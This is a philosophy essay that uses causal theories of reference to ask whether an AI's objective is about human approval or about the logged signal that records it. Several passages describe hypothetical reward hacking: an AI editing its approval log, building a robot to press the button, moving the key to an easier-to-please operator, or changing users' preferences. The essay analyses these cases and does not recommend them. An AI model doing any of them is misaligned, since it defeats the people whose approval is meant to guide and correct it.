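# Causal theories of reference and what an AI's objective is about

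## The chain from a person to a logged signal

Causal theories of reference try to explain how a word or thought comes to be about one thing rather than another. They start from the idea that a thought of dogs is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. Philosophers developed these theories from the 1970s onwards, first for names and then for mental states. AI safety researchers later met a similar problem in engineering. Developers train AI systems on records of human approval, and each record is the end of a chain of causes that begins with a person. A system trained this way might come to pursue the approval, the record, or something in between. Which of these its objective is about is a question of reference, and different theories imply different answers.

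### The approval example

A person looks at a piece of work by an AI system and judges it good. She presses a key, and a computer logs the press. Five variables describe what happens, each a cause of the next:

J → F → K → L → R

J is the person's judgement, F the movement of her finger, K the closing of the key, and L the signal that the computer writes to its log. R is an internal state of the AI that L causes. If R then steers the AI's behaviour towards some outcome, it is a goal state.

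The step from L to R is training. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and then receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In the simplest version of the approval example the reward is L itself: 1 for a logged approval, 0 for none. Developers of language models usually add a step. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these marks to give every response a score, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. The usual statistical assumption is that

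P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the quality of a response, which nobody observes. Two responses of equal quality give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The algorithm looks for the scores that make the recorded marks most probable. In one example from Liu and colleagues, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that the information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the answer that named Ramaphosa. If the annotator had clicked on the Zuma answer by mistake, that mark would have been recorded in the same way as a considered preference. The formula treats the marks as noisy evidence of what people prefer, but the fitting procedure receives only the marks.

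As long as the equipment works and the person is careful, J, F, K and L occur together or not at all, so ordinary training data cannot show which of them the AI's goal is about. Some occur without the others only when a link in the chain fails or something interferes with the chain. In the table below, each column is a candidate objective, and "yes" means the objective is satisfied in that case.

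| Case | The person approves (J) | Her finger moves (F) | The key closes (K) | The log shows approval (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link works | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| She approves and presses, but the key fails | yes | yes | no | no |
| She does not approve, but presses the key by accident | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone alters the log; she has neither approved nor pressed | no | no | no | yes |
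| A drug makes her approve of work she would have rejected, and she presses | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The drug case gives the same pattern as the case in which every link works. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in the drug case needs another candidate for what the objective is about, such as the judgement she would have made without the drug. An objective that is about the person rather than the log may still be about the wrong thing in the person.

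The cases are modelled on an example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in which users teach an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One user puts objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry. The labels can go wrong because a plastic strawberry fools her, because she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, or because the AI builds a small robot that presses the button. The robot would satisfy an objective about the key or the log, but not one about the finger. Yudkowsky's intended object, the strawberry, is further back in the chain than anybody's judgement. In the approval example, the intended object is the judgement itself, which makes the chain shorter and the cases easier to compare.

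Engineers have studied the two cases in which something interferes with the chain, which they call tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its observed reward. By this definition, an agent that maximises L and can edit the log has an instrumental goal to edit it. If the log feeds a fixed reward function, Everitt and colleagues would class the edit as tampering with that function's input. If the log supplies the feedback that trains the reward function, they would class the edit as feedback tampering, which they group with changes to the function itself.

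The closest match for the drug case is *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which is about systems that gain reward by changing what their users like. It compares the policy the system learned (its rule for choosing an action in each state) with the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. By the paper's definition, the system exploits user tampering if the two policies choose different actions in some state. The test doesn't require a fault between the finger and the log, so it can detect a problem that the table's four columns miss.

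### Content, error and distance

The content of a state is what it is about, and it determines when the state is true or, for a goal state, when the goal is satisfied. A referent is the thing in the world that a word or state picks out. In "the supervisor approves", the referent of "the supervisor" is a particular woman, and the content of the whole sentence is that she approves.

A state misrepresents when its content does not match the facts. Suppose R is a kind of belief, and an accidental key press produces it. R is false if its content is that the person approves, but true if its content is that the key has closed. The physical events are the same in both cases, so we cannot say whether the AI has made a mistake until we settle what R is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that many philosophers think a state must be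 able to misrepresent in order to represent at all. For example, a state is a belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day without sun.

Mere indication cannot be false. Smoke in a forest means fire, and measles spots mean measles, in the sense that the first would not occur without the second. If the spots appeared without measles, they would simply not mean measles. By contrast, the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is well, and is then false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* draws this contrast and explains why "a state is about whatever causes it" fails as a theory. A fox in poor light may produce the state that dogs normally produce, and so may a dose of LSD. Explaining why the state then means "dog" and not "dog or fox" is known as the disjunction problem.

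A causal theory must also settle how far back along the chain to look. The causes nearest to a state are its proximal causes, and those further back are its distal causes. When someone sees a dog, the image on the retina is proximal and the dog is distal. For R, the logged signal is proximal and the person's judgement is distal. The distality problem is to explain why a state is about the dog and not the retinal image, given that the dog always affects the state through that image. The accidental key press is like the fox, because in both cases an unsuitable cause produces the usual effect. But even when nothing has gone wrong, we still have to choose between the judgement and the log, just as we do between the dog and the retinal image.

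A naturalistic theory explains content by causes, probabilities or selection, without presupposing meaning or intention. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning is not naturalistic in this sense. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have some effect on her audience through their recognition of that intention. This explains the meaning of words by the content of intentions, but does not explain that content. Saying that R is about approval because the designers meant it to be is the same sort of explanation.

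### Three bearers of reference

An AI's "objective" can mean any of three things. The designers may have a sentence, such as "produce work that the supervisor approves of". The code contains a quantity, such as the sum of the logged signals or the score from a reward model. The trained system may also have a goal state. If someone alters the log, the coded quantity goes up, but the designers' sentence is not satisfied. Whether the goal state is satisfied depends on its content, which is in dispute.

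*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly distinguishes between the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. But it helps to distinguish behaviour from goal state, because a system that pursues approval and one that pursues log entries can behave identically as long as approval and log entries coincide.

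Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a trained system's goal need not be the quantity that its training maximised. Turner describes an AI that has earned reward, through a button, for collecting trash. Training strengthened the computations that led it to grab trash, but never strengthened any thoughts about reinforcement, so the AI may know that the button causes reinforcement and still have no motive to press it. On this view, reward shapes the goal state without becoming its object. However, the pseudonymous writer gwern has argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments on the point.

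Work on natural agents offers a third position. De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes, in a set of slides, that biological reward signals are evidence about a latent quantity of value, much as retinal signals are evidence about distance. The mind optimises the latent quantity and uses the signal only to update its estimate of that quantity. If an AI worked like this, L would inform its goal state, but the goal would be about something other than L. None of these positions yet specifies what that is, though all of them give a reason to treat the goal state separately from the code.

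### Borrowed content

The sign "%" means percent, and a red octagon at a junction means that drivers must stop, because people have agreed to use them that way. Content that comes from such agreement is called derived content. Causal theories of mental content usually assume that thoughts do not get their content this way, since people could think about how to cross a junction before anyone had put up a sign. On that assumption, thoughts have underived content, which is what the theories are meant to explain.

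The designers' sentence clearly has derived content, because an English sentence means what its speakers use it to mean. The coded quantity can also get its meaning from people. A processor adds up the same numbers whether the variable is called "approval" or "x7", but engineers built the system to measure approval and read its output that way. When the log has been altered, they can say that the number is wrong because they decided what it should measure.

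The goal state is a harder case. Nobody wrote R into the program or assigned it a meaning, and the designers may not know that it exists. Suppose they find it and label it "approval". The label changes how they talk about R but not what R does. If R was steering the system towards log entries before, it still is. A defender of borrowed content could reply that training is itself purposeful. On this view, the designers keep whatever produces approved work, as an engineer selects a part for a job, and R acquires a function from their purpose. R could then be about approval even in a system that pursues log entries, and such a system would count as defective. This position is coherent, but it presupposes the designers' intentions, so it is not a naturalistic explanation. It also doesn't predict what the system will do when the log fails to match what people actually approve of.

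If R has underived content, that content has to come from physical facts about R (what causes it, what it causes, or how it came to be there). Causal theorists accept this consequence for machines in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "genuinely thinking robot or computer" would need some internal components with underived content "in virtue of purely physical conditions". The encyclopedia's *Intentionality* reports that Daniel Dennett sees no sharp line between original (underived) and derived content, because natural selection produced the supposedly original kind. Dennett treats talk of beliefs and goals as a tool for predicting what a system will do, so someone who follows him would ask which description of R best predicts the AI's behaviour in cases like those in the table.

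R might also represent nothing. Philosophers separate the question of why a state represents anything from why it represents one thing in particular, and whether R represents the judgement or the log is a question only if R represents something.

### Direction of fit

Beliefs and goals both have content, but a belief should match the world, while a goal is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a shopper who uses a list to decide what to buy and a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective should correct it, but if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in the shopping. John Searle later described beliefs and desires as having different directions of fit.

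So if the person does not approve, R is wrong if it is a belief that she approves, but if it is a goal that she approve, it is only unsatisfied and there is nothing to correct. The table of cases is about goals, so a "no" in it does not mean that the AI has made a mistake.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, oppose using direction of fit to explain what beliefs and desires are. The distinction is also hard to apply to some machines. *Direction of Fit*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a robot that shakes hands using an expectation of how a handshake goes. A single parameter sets how far the robot revises that expectation during the handshake. At a low setting the robot imposes its expectation and grips firmly, so the expectation works something like a goal. At a high setting the robot gives way and grips weakly, so the expectation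 works something like a belief. The essay makes a similar point about chat models, whose refusal to discuss a topic can be described as a desire that the assistant character avoid it or as a firm expectation that the character never discusses it. R could well be mixed in this way, both registering that approval has arrived and steering the system towards more of it. The established name for representations with both kinds of content, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is "pushmi-pullyu" representations.

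It also reports that theorists have studied content that informs far more than content that gets something done. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that the standard accounts of what makes a state a representation do not carry over from the first kind to the second. On one account, a state represents a thing if it has the function of tracking that thing, but a goal need not track anything. On another, a state represents by standing in for an object in reasoning, as the parts of a mental simulation do, and it is unclear what a goal would stand in for. Ward proposes that a state that shapes behaviour is a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome by a route that is not tied to any particular behaviour. The firing of a nerve cell that contracts a muscle fails this test, so it is only a trigger.

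In the approval example, the proposal excludes an R that only triggers one stock phrase that annotators like. It admits an R that gets approval by whatever means the situation allows, such as a clearer explanation in one case and a corrected calculation in another. This flexibility would show that R represents some outcome, but not whether that outcome is the judgement or the log entry, since a clearer explanation or a corrected calculation produces both.

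Causal theories face a further difficulty with goals because of the order of events. When a dog causes a thought of a dog, the dog comes first, but the approval that would satisfy R has not happened yet and may never happen. If it does, it will be partly an effect of R. Earlier judgements, key presses and log entries caused R. Anyone who extends a causal theory from beliefs to goals must therefore argue either that a goal gets its object from those past causes or that it is built out of belief-like states that already have an object. The alternative is to look for a goal's content among the effects it has, or was selected for having.

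## Reference by causal history: names, photographs and persons, 1970–1987

Theories that look for a referent among past causes began with proper names. Before 1970 many philosophers held some form of the description theory, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this theory a speaker associates a name with a description, such as "the man who denounced Catiline" for "Cicero", and the name refers to whoever fits it. Later versions used a cluster of descriptions, some weighted more than others, and the name referred to whoever fit most of them. An AI could refer in this way. A file of ten statements it keeps on an operator would then be about the one person who fits most of them.

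### Gödel, Schmidt and the chain of uses

Saul Kripke attacked the description theory in lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He objected that many speakers know too little about a person to describe him uniquely. Someone who knows only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" has no description that fits Feynman alone, yet still uses the name to refer to him. Speakers can also be wrong. Suppose all that someone believes about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt really did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Schmidt then fits her description, but she still refers to Gödel when she uses his name, and her belief about him is false.

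A defender of the description theory can say instead that "Gödel" means "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replied that this is circular, because people must already be referring to Gödel to attribute a proof to him. If each of them means only "the man the others credit", nobody's use of the name refers to anyone.

In Kripke's picture, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone much later in this chain still refers to him when she uses the name, even if she has forgotten where she heard of him. Each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition, although a causal link to the emperor remains.

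Kripke offered this as a better picture rather than a theory, because he had no sufficient conditions for reference. A causal chain may lead from "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to the saint. He also pointed out that the picture assumes an intention to keep the same reference, so it is not a naturalistic theory. When an engineer types an operator's name into an AI's records, the entry gets its content from the engineer's intention. The picture doesn't explain whether a trained system could have such an intention, or what else could preserve reference.

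Descriptions keep one role in Kripke's account, which is to fix what a name refers to. The astronomer Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet that disturbed the orbits of certain others. The name did not become short for that description. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would not have disturbed those orbits, but it would still have been Neptune. Kripke calls a name a rigid designator because it refers to the same thing even when we talk about how things might have gone.

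This distinction matters for goals because they concern situations that a system might bring about. Suppose engineers introduce the term "the operator" for the woman who presses the key on Monday morning, and give an AI the goal of getting the operator's approval. If the term works as a name, the goal is about her approval, even if someone else has the key on Tuesday. If it is short for "whoever presses the key", the AI can satisfy the goal by getting the key to someone who is easier to please.

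### Water, Madagascar and a photograph

Hilary Putnam gave a similar account of words for kinds of stuff in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers and taps looks like water but has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have been alike in every internal respect that matters. Yet the speaker on Earth used "water" to refer to H₂O and her double used it for XYZ, because each community applied the word to the samples around it and to whatever was the same liquid as those samples.

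Two AI systems could differ in the same way. Suppose developers train both from the same starting point on identical logs, one recording the judgements of an operator called Lund and the other those of a stranger who happened to judge every item the same way. The systems end up the same inside and would behave alike in the same circumstances. If causal history fixes reference, their goal states are still about different people, and nobody could discover this by inspecting the systems. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, describes a widely held view in computational psychology that physically identical individuals are psychologically identical, so psychology should ignore differences of this kind. That may be good advice for predicting what the systems will do, but it does not help to decide whether a system's goal is satisfied when Lund approves and the stranger does not.

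Kripke's causal chain does not easily account for names that change their referent by accident. Gareth Evans raised this objection in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), summarised in the University of Washington's *Evans*. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard. The name became attached to the island, even though everyone in the chain may have meant to keep the old reference. Evans proposed that the important causal link runs from a thing's "states and doings" to the information that speakers associate with the name. On his account, the name refers to the dominant source of that information, even if much of it is false.

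In another of Evans's cases, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves town. Fifty years later a stranger arrives and lives as a hermit, and the town elders mistake him for Turnip. The younger residents learn the name from the elders. After the elders die, most of what the residents associate with "Turnip" may come from the hermit, in which case the name now refers to him. If the elders had passed on enough about the original Turnip, the name could still refer to the man who left.

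Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive shift in what "Madagascar" refers to to the sixteenth century. He distinguishes this real case from the Gödel case by separating de re intentions, which concern a particular thing, from de dicto intentions, which concern whatever meets some condition. A sailor who looks at the island and calls it "Madagascar" intends to talk about that island, while nobody who says "Gödel" has Schmidt in mind.

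In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) defends the causal theory but accepts that the name changed its referent. He argues that people can introduce a name without meaning to. Whether an utterance was a mistake or the start of a new practice depends on what happens later, just as later events made one of Louis Armstrong's recordings the first instance of scat music. This account is more useful to historians than to a system that has to act now, because the facts that decide whom the system's goal is about may not be available yet.

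In 1977, Dennis Stampe extended the causal idea from names to representations in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it, even though it looks equally like both twins and might even be a poor likeness. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, names this as an advantage of causation over resemblance. However closely two tigers resemble each other, only one of them made a given set of prints.

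Suppose engineers register Lund with an AI by name, key and camera. Later a colleague, Weber, takes over her job, login and key, and nobody updates the records.

On Kripke's account, the name in the records still refers to Lund, because the engineers took it from people who used it for her. On the description theory, it refers to Weber once most of the file is true of him, and on Evans's theory, once most of the file comes from him. If Weber fills the file with lies about himself, the name refers to him on Evans's theory, but on the description theory it may refer to nobody, because the lies may not be true of anyone.

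The key has no name on it and resembles nobody. If we treat its signals like photographs, each one is a trace of whoever pressed the key, so Tuesday's signals are traces of Weber, who pressed it that day. But if the key served only to introduce "the operator" as a name for Lund, a system that takes Tuesday's signals as Lund's approval is mistaken.

The stored photograph is of Lund, even if she has an identical twin. Face-recognition software compares images by resemblance, so it might admit the twin too. Stampe's account explains why this would be an error.

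### The qua problem

When the camera takes Lund's picture, it is in causal contact with a person, a body, a face and a time-slice of her, the brief stage of her life that the exposure captures. The same procedure also opens an account. Causal contact alone does not determine which of these the registration names. Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem in 1983, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the registration names Lund as a person or as something else. Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, finds an earlier version in a footnote by Kripke about Peter Geach. Geach held that someone who names a man by pointing has to add "that man", or his audience may think he is pointing at a nose.

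The possible answers lead to different objectives. If the registration names the account, Weber's approvals count as soon as he logs in. If it names the face, a good enough mask may count. If it names the time-slice, no later approval can count, because that stage of Lund's life is over.

Words for kinds have the same problem. A tiger is also a feline, a mammal and an animal, so contact with one tiger does not settle which kind a new word names, or whether it names only that tiger. "Approval" has this problem too, because the same sample judgements may be cases of thinking the work good, being relieved that it is finished, and being willing to press a key.

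Michael Devitt and Sterelny proposed a hybrid theory to repair the causal account. On their theory, causal contact connects the name to what is in front of the speaker, and a description in her mind, such as "this person", settles what sort of thing she is naming. They saw that the repair has limits, since the first people to use a word for light probably described it in ways that nothing satisfies, and we still take them to have been talking about light. The words in the description also need referents. As Papic points out, some basic expressions must eventually refer without descriptions, and Devitt and Sterelny do not say how those avoid the qua problem. The registration borrows its content from engineers if they supply the word "person", but if the system has to supply it, we need to explain how one of its states came to mean "person".

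In 2023 Max Deutsch argued that the problem doesn't arise. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, it does so because it is hot, not because it is acidic. Similarly, if a man meets an elephant and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", he may be responding to its being an elephant, not to its being loud. The word would then name elephants without his needing a description to pick them out.

Papic replies that many properties are relevant to any one effect. On a common counterfactual test, a property is relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. Heat passes this test for the beaker, but the thickness of the glass may pass too. This is not a problem in physics, where an effect can depend on many things, but a word needs one referent. Adam would not have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe, yet neither its size nor its location is part of what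 "elephant" means. He also would not have spoken without intending to name something, which brings mental content back into the explanation. For Lund's registration, her face, the open account and her position in front of the camera all pass the test.

I think this is a good answer to Deutsch, but it doesn't rule out a causal relation more selective than relevance. Papic concludes only that purely causal theories have not yet solved the problem.

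### From events to a person

A causal theory of reference to persons also needs a step from events to things. The causes in the approval example are events: Lund judges the work, her finger moves, and the key closes. Lund herself is a thing to which events happen, and she existed before the first of these judgements. Philosophers of the period seldom discussed this step. Fodor assumes that what a state represents is the sort of thing that can be a cause, and his examples are states of affairs such as John's going to the store. Evans traces information to a thing's states and doings, and then says that the name refers to the thing.

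Jaegwon Kim's account of events offers one way to take the step. For Kim an event is an object's having a property at a time, so we can write the judgement as

(Lund, judging the work good, 10:02).

The rule "take the object in the event as the referent" doesn't determine which event to use. The finger's movement is (finger, moving, 10:03), so its object is the finger, but the closing of the key and the change in the log have their own objects. On Donald Davidson's account, events are particulars without an object built into them, so we would need a different rule, such as "take the agent of the event", and calling someone an agent usually implies that she acted on an intention.

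Another approach is to look for something involved in every relevant episode. If Lund approved ten thousand pieces of work and wore out two keys doing so, this test rules out the keys, because no single key was involved throughout. But it doesn't single out Lund, because her body, her account and the log were all involved every time. Even if a theory could identify Lund from the events, the objective is that she approve of future work, so the theory must also recover the property of approving.

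### Putting the causal relation into a description

If descriptive and causal theories each need the other, we could try to include the causal relation in the description. Causal descriptivism does this by associating a name with a description such as "whoever stands at the origin of the chain that led to my use of this name". In the approval example, the description would be "whoever stands in that causal relation to this log". Frederick Kroon defended the view in his 1987 paper "Causal Descriptivism", and alignment writers have since revived the dispute between descriptive and causal theories.

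Kripke had discussed the idea, which he credits to Robert Nozick, in a footnote. If anyone could state the conditions for reference without using the notion of reference, a name would refer to whatever met those conditions, so some description theory would be trivially true. Kripke doubted that anyone had such a statement. He added that the description would be completely different from the sort Frege and Russell had in mind.

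Reference by causal history would also have to follow the actual chain, not the speaker's idea of it. Peter Strawson had suggested that a speaker can borrow a reference by meaning "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". Kripke imagined a speaker who heard of the Roman orator from Smith but wrongly remembers hearing of him from Jones, who uses "Cicero" for a German spy. On Strawson's account, the speaker refers to the spy. The same could happen if an AI's records listed a wire as coming from Lund's key when it came from Weber's. "The person the records connect to this wire" would then pick out Lund, while "the person whose presses in fact reach the log through this wire" would pick out Weber.

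It is difficult to define "such a relation". An intruder who alters the log also causes an entry in it. To exclude her, we can write "whoever caused these entries by judging the work and pressing the key". This also excludes someone who presses the key by accident, but it includes a person who approves the work because of a drug. The description also needs a date, because otherwise the AI could make a different person fit it by putting that person in charge of the key. We should therefore write "whoever in fact caused the entries made before deployment".

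With these additions the description identifies Lund, and the word "whoever" answers the qua problem by specifying a person. But this works for readers who already understand "person", "judging" and "cause". Engineers do, so causal descriptivism may be a good way for them to write their own sentence, but it gives a trained system the same objective only if the system's states also have those meanings.

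### "Just more theory"

In the late 1970s Putnam argued that no text can fix the reference of its own words, however much we add to it. Suppose an interpretation I assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. Let π be any rearrangement that pairs every object with exactly one object, and define a new interpretation I*:

I*(a) = π(I(a)) for each name a

I*(F) = {π(x) : x is in I(F)} for each predicate F

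Then I(a) is in I(F) exactly when I*(a) is in I*(F), so "a is F" has the same truth value under both interpretations. If we rearrange the objects in relations in the same way, this holds for every sentence of standard logic.

For example, suppose π swaps Lund with the log server and leaves everything else alone. "Lund" now refers to the server, "approves" applies to the server whenever Lund approves, and "Lund approves" is true on the same occasions as before. Putnam argued that it is "just more theory" to reply that "Lund" refers to Lund because she stands in the right causal relation to uses of the name. If we add the sentence "'Lund' refers to the person whose judgements cause these entries", the rearrangement also changes what "refers", "person" and "cause" apply to, and the sentence is true under the new interpretation. Developers who put such a sentence into an AI's training text add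 more text that needs interpreting, which does not help if nothing outside the text gives it meaning.

David Lewis replied in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that Putnam had misread the causal theory. The theory requires the right interpretation to respect causation itself, rather than to make a sentence about causation true. Lund's key is connected to the log whatever anyone writes about the connection. Putnam could ask what makes Lewis's word "causation" refer to causation, but if Lewis is right, causation can constrain reference even if nobody can state the constraint. I think this defeats the "just more theory" objection, but it doesn't show that the causal theory is true or which causal relation matters.

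Lewis relied mainly on naturalness rather than causation, partly because he was sympathetic to causal descriptivism. He held that some properties are more natural than others, because they mark real similarities between things, and that natural properties are more eligible to be what our words refer to. The rearranged meaning of "approves" applies to the server when Lund approves and to other people when they themselves approve. This groups together things that have little in common, so on Lewis's view "approves" has its ordinary meaning.

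Penelope Maddy made a similar appeal in 1984 to answer the qua problem. In her account, a naming event picks out the natural kind that the speaker's perceptual mechanisms detect. Papic objects that if a name always refers to the most natural detectable candidate, it is hard to see how anyone could name anything less natural. The approval example has the same problem. Naturalness counts against an objective such as "approvals until 2030 and log entries afterwards", but a key closure is an ordinary physical event. Lewis measured naturalness partly by how directly we could define something in terms of the most basic properties, and a key closure is probably easier to define that way than a person's judgement. A defender could say that judgements are more natural than this suggests because they explain more of what people do. Without some such adjustment, Lewis's constraint might favour key closures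 over a person's judgements.

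## Information and the disjunction problem, 1981–1990

Lewis's reply to Putnam left open which causal relation gives a state its content. The simplest candidate is reliable causation, where a state is about whatever regularly causes it. Fodor called this the crude causal theory. *Covariance II*, a book chapter on his work, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that a token (a single occurrence) of a mental symbol denotes the thing that caused it. The second is that the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. The theory immediately faces two problems, because some things that are not cats cause the "cat" symbol, and not every cat causes it.

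The first is the disjunction problem, which makes error impossible on the crude theory. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, imagines a symbol that means "horse" and a cow that looks enough like a horse to trigger it. The crude theory includes in the symbol's meaning every property that is enough, by law, to cause it, so the symbol means "horse or cow" and the thinker has made no mistake. Fodor had reached the same result in 1984 from the nature of causation. Only something that actually happens can be a cause, so if whatever causes a state also makes it true, the state is true whenever it occurs. An AI whose state R was caused by an accidental key press would have correctly registered "an approval or an accidental press".

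Unwanted causes can also arise without a mistake. Boghossian points out that a thought about platypuses can lead to a thought about cows without anyone taking a platypus for a cow. Similarly, a novel about a delighted supervisor might activate R in a system that reads it. A causal theorist must pick out the one law that fixes a state's content from all the laws that govern that state, without mentioning meaning.

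### Information with a probability of one

Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) replaced bare causation with a relation he took from communication theory. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is, given the reading, is one. This can hold even if nobody reads the gauge.

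The probabilities must reflect a lawful dependence. If your telephone just happens to ring whenever a stranger's does, it carries no information about the calls he receives. Similarly, Lund's log carries information about her but none about the stranger who happened to judge every item as she did. The log would have been different if her judgements had been different, but his judgements had no effect on it.

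Dretske had several reasons for setting the probability at one. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both. A lower threshold would also violate what he called the xerox principle, which he wanted to keep: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. In the approval example, suppose each of the log, the key and the finger makes the step before it 99 per cent certain. The log might then make the judgement only about 97 per cent certain, and a long enough chain would bring the figure below any threshold less than one. Dretske also saw no principled way to choose a lower threshold.

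*Probability and information*, by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, argues that the requirement was a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. An obvious worry is that almost nothing would carry information under this requirement, since a gauge can always break. Dretske answered that communication theory already treats some things as fixed, which he called the channel conditions. A voltmeter's spring could go soft, but an engineer who calculates what the meter transmits gives that possibility a probability of zero. Dretske accepted that deciding what counts as fixed has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element".

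Whether the approval log can carry the information that the person approved depends on that decision. If one entry in a thousand is a forgery, the probability that she approved, given an entry, is at most 0.999, so the log does not carry that information. If the log's security counts as a channel condition, the probability of forgery is zero, and the same log can carry it. Treating a spring as stable is harmless in most laboratories, but a developer who worries about tampering would assume that problem away by treating the log as secure.

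Even a perfect channel leaves several candidates for what a signal is about. In Dretske's doorbell example, the sound you hear carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. By the xerox principle, the sound then also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Likewise, if the equipment is reliable, the logged signal carries the information that the key closed, that the finger moved and that the person approved. Anyone who wants R to be about just one of these needs a further principle.

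Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, help explain why probability alone cannot determine what a belief state is about. They consider the rule that a belief state is about X when the probability of X, given the state, is one. If that probability is one for "dog", it is also one for "dog or fox", because a disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts. The rule therefore cannot distinguish the two, and it cannot distinguish the dog from the retinal image if the state guarantees both. Roche and Sober compared eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could solve the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none could solve both.

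### The learning period

In any case, Dretske needed more than information to explain false belief, because information in his sense cannot be false. He compared mental states to the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means water even where the map-maker has put it in the wrong place, because people have given ink of that type the function of carrying information about water. Dretske proposed that states of a child's brain acquire such functions through learning, without anyone assigning them. An adult shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until some internal structure responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has become active without the information it developed to carry, and her belief is false.

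The proposal depends on a boundary between learning and use. Dretske wrote that during learning, teachers take special care that the signals are good enough to carry the required information. Afterwards, poorer signals can trigger the structure. Fodor's first objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns this boundary. Children use words both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before their usage settles, and there may be no moment at which learning stops.

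This complaint has less force against an AI whose developers stop updating it on a known date. Fodor's other objection applies to machines and children alike. Suppose a pupil learns "dog" from dogs alone, finishes her training, and then applies the word to a fox. If the fox had walked past on the last day of training, she would have applied the word to it then too. So she may have learned "dog or fox" all along, and the teacher never showed her a fox. A naturalistic theory cannot rule this out by appealing to the teacher's intention that she learn "dog". Likewise, if someone had forged an entry during the last week of training, it would have triggered R. The absence of forgeries from the training data therefore does not exclude them from what R represents.

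Dretske did discuss a related difficulty. Any signal that carries the information that a child is looking at water also carries the information that there are oxygen atoms in front of her, so this information alone does not explain why she has learned "water" and not "oxygen". He suggested testing her with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she does not respond to them, she has not become sensitive to oxygen. The corresponding test for R is a forged log entry, one with no actual approval. A system that relies on a single log would respond to the forged entry just as it does to a genuine one, so by Dretske's method, its training has made it sensitive to the log.

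### Normal conditions

Stampe had suggested in 1977 that a state's content depends on what causes it when conditions are right. A tree's rings indicate its age if the weather has been normal, but a very bad year may leave no ring. Similarly, a state could mean "dog" because only dogs cause it in good light, at a reasonable distance and in a sober observer. The fox at dusk and the dose of LSD would then cause the state without fixing its content.

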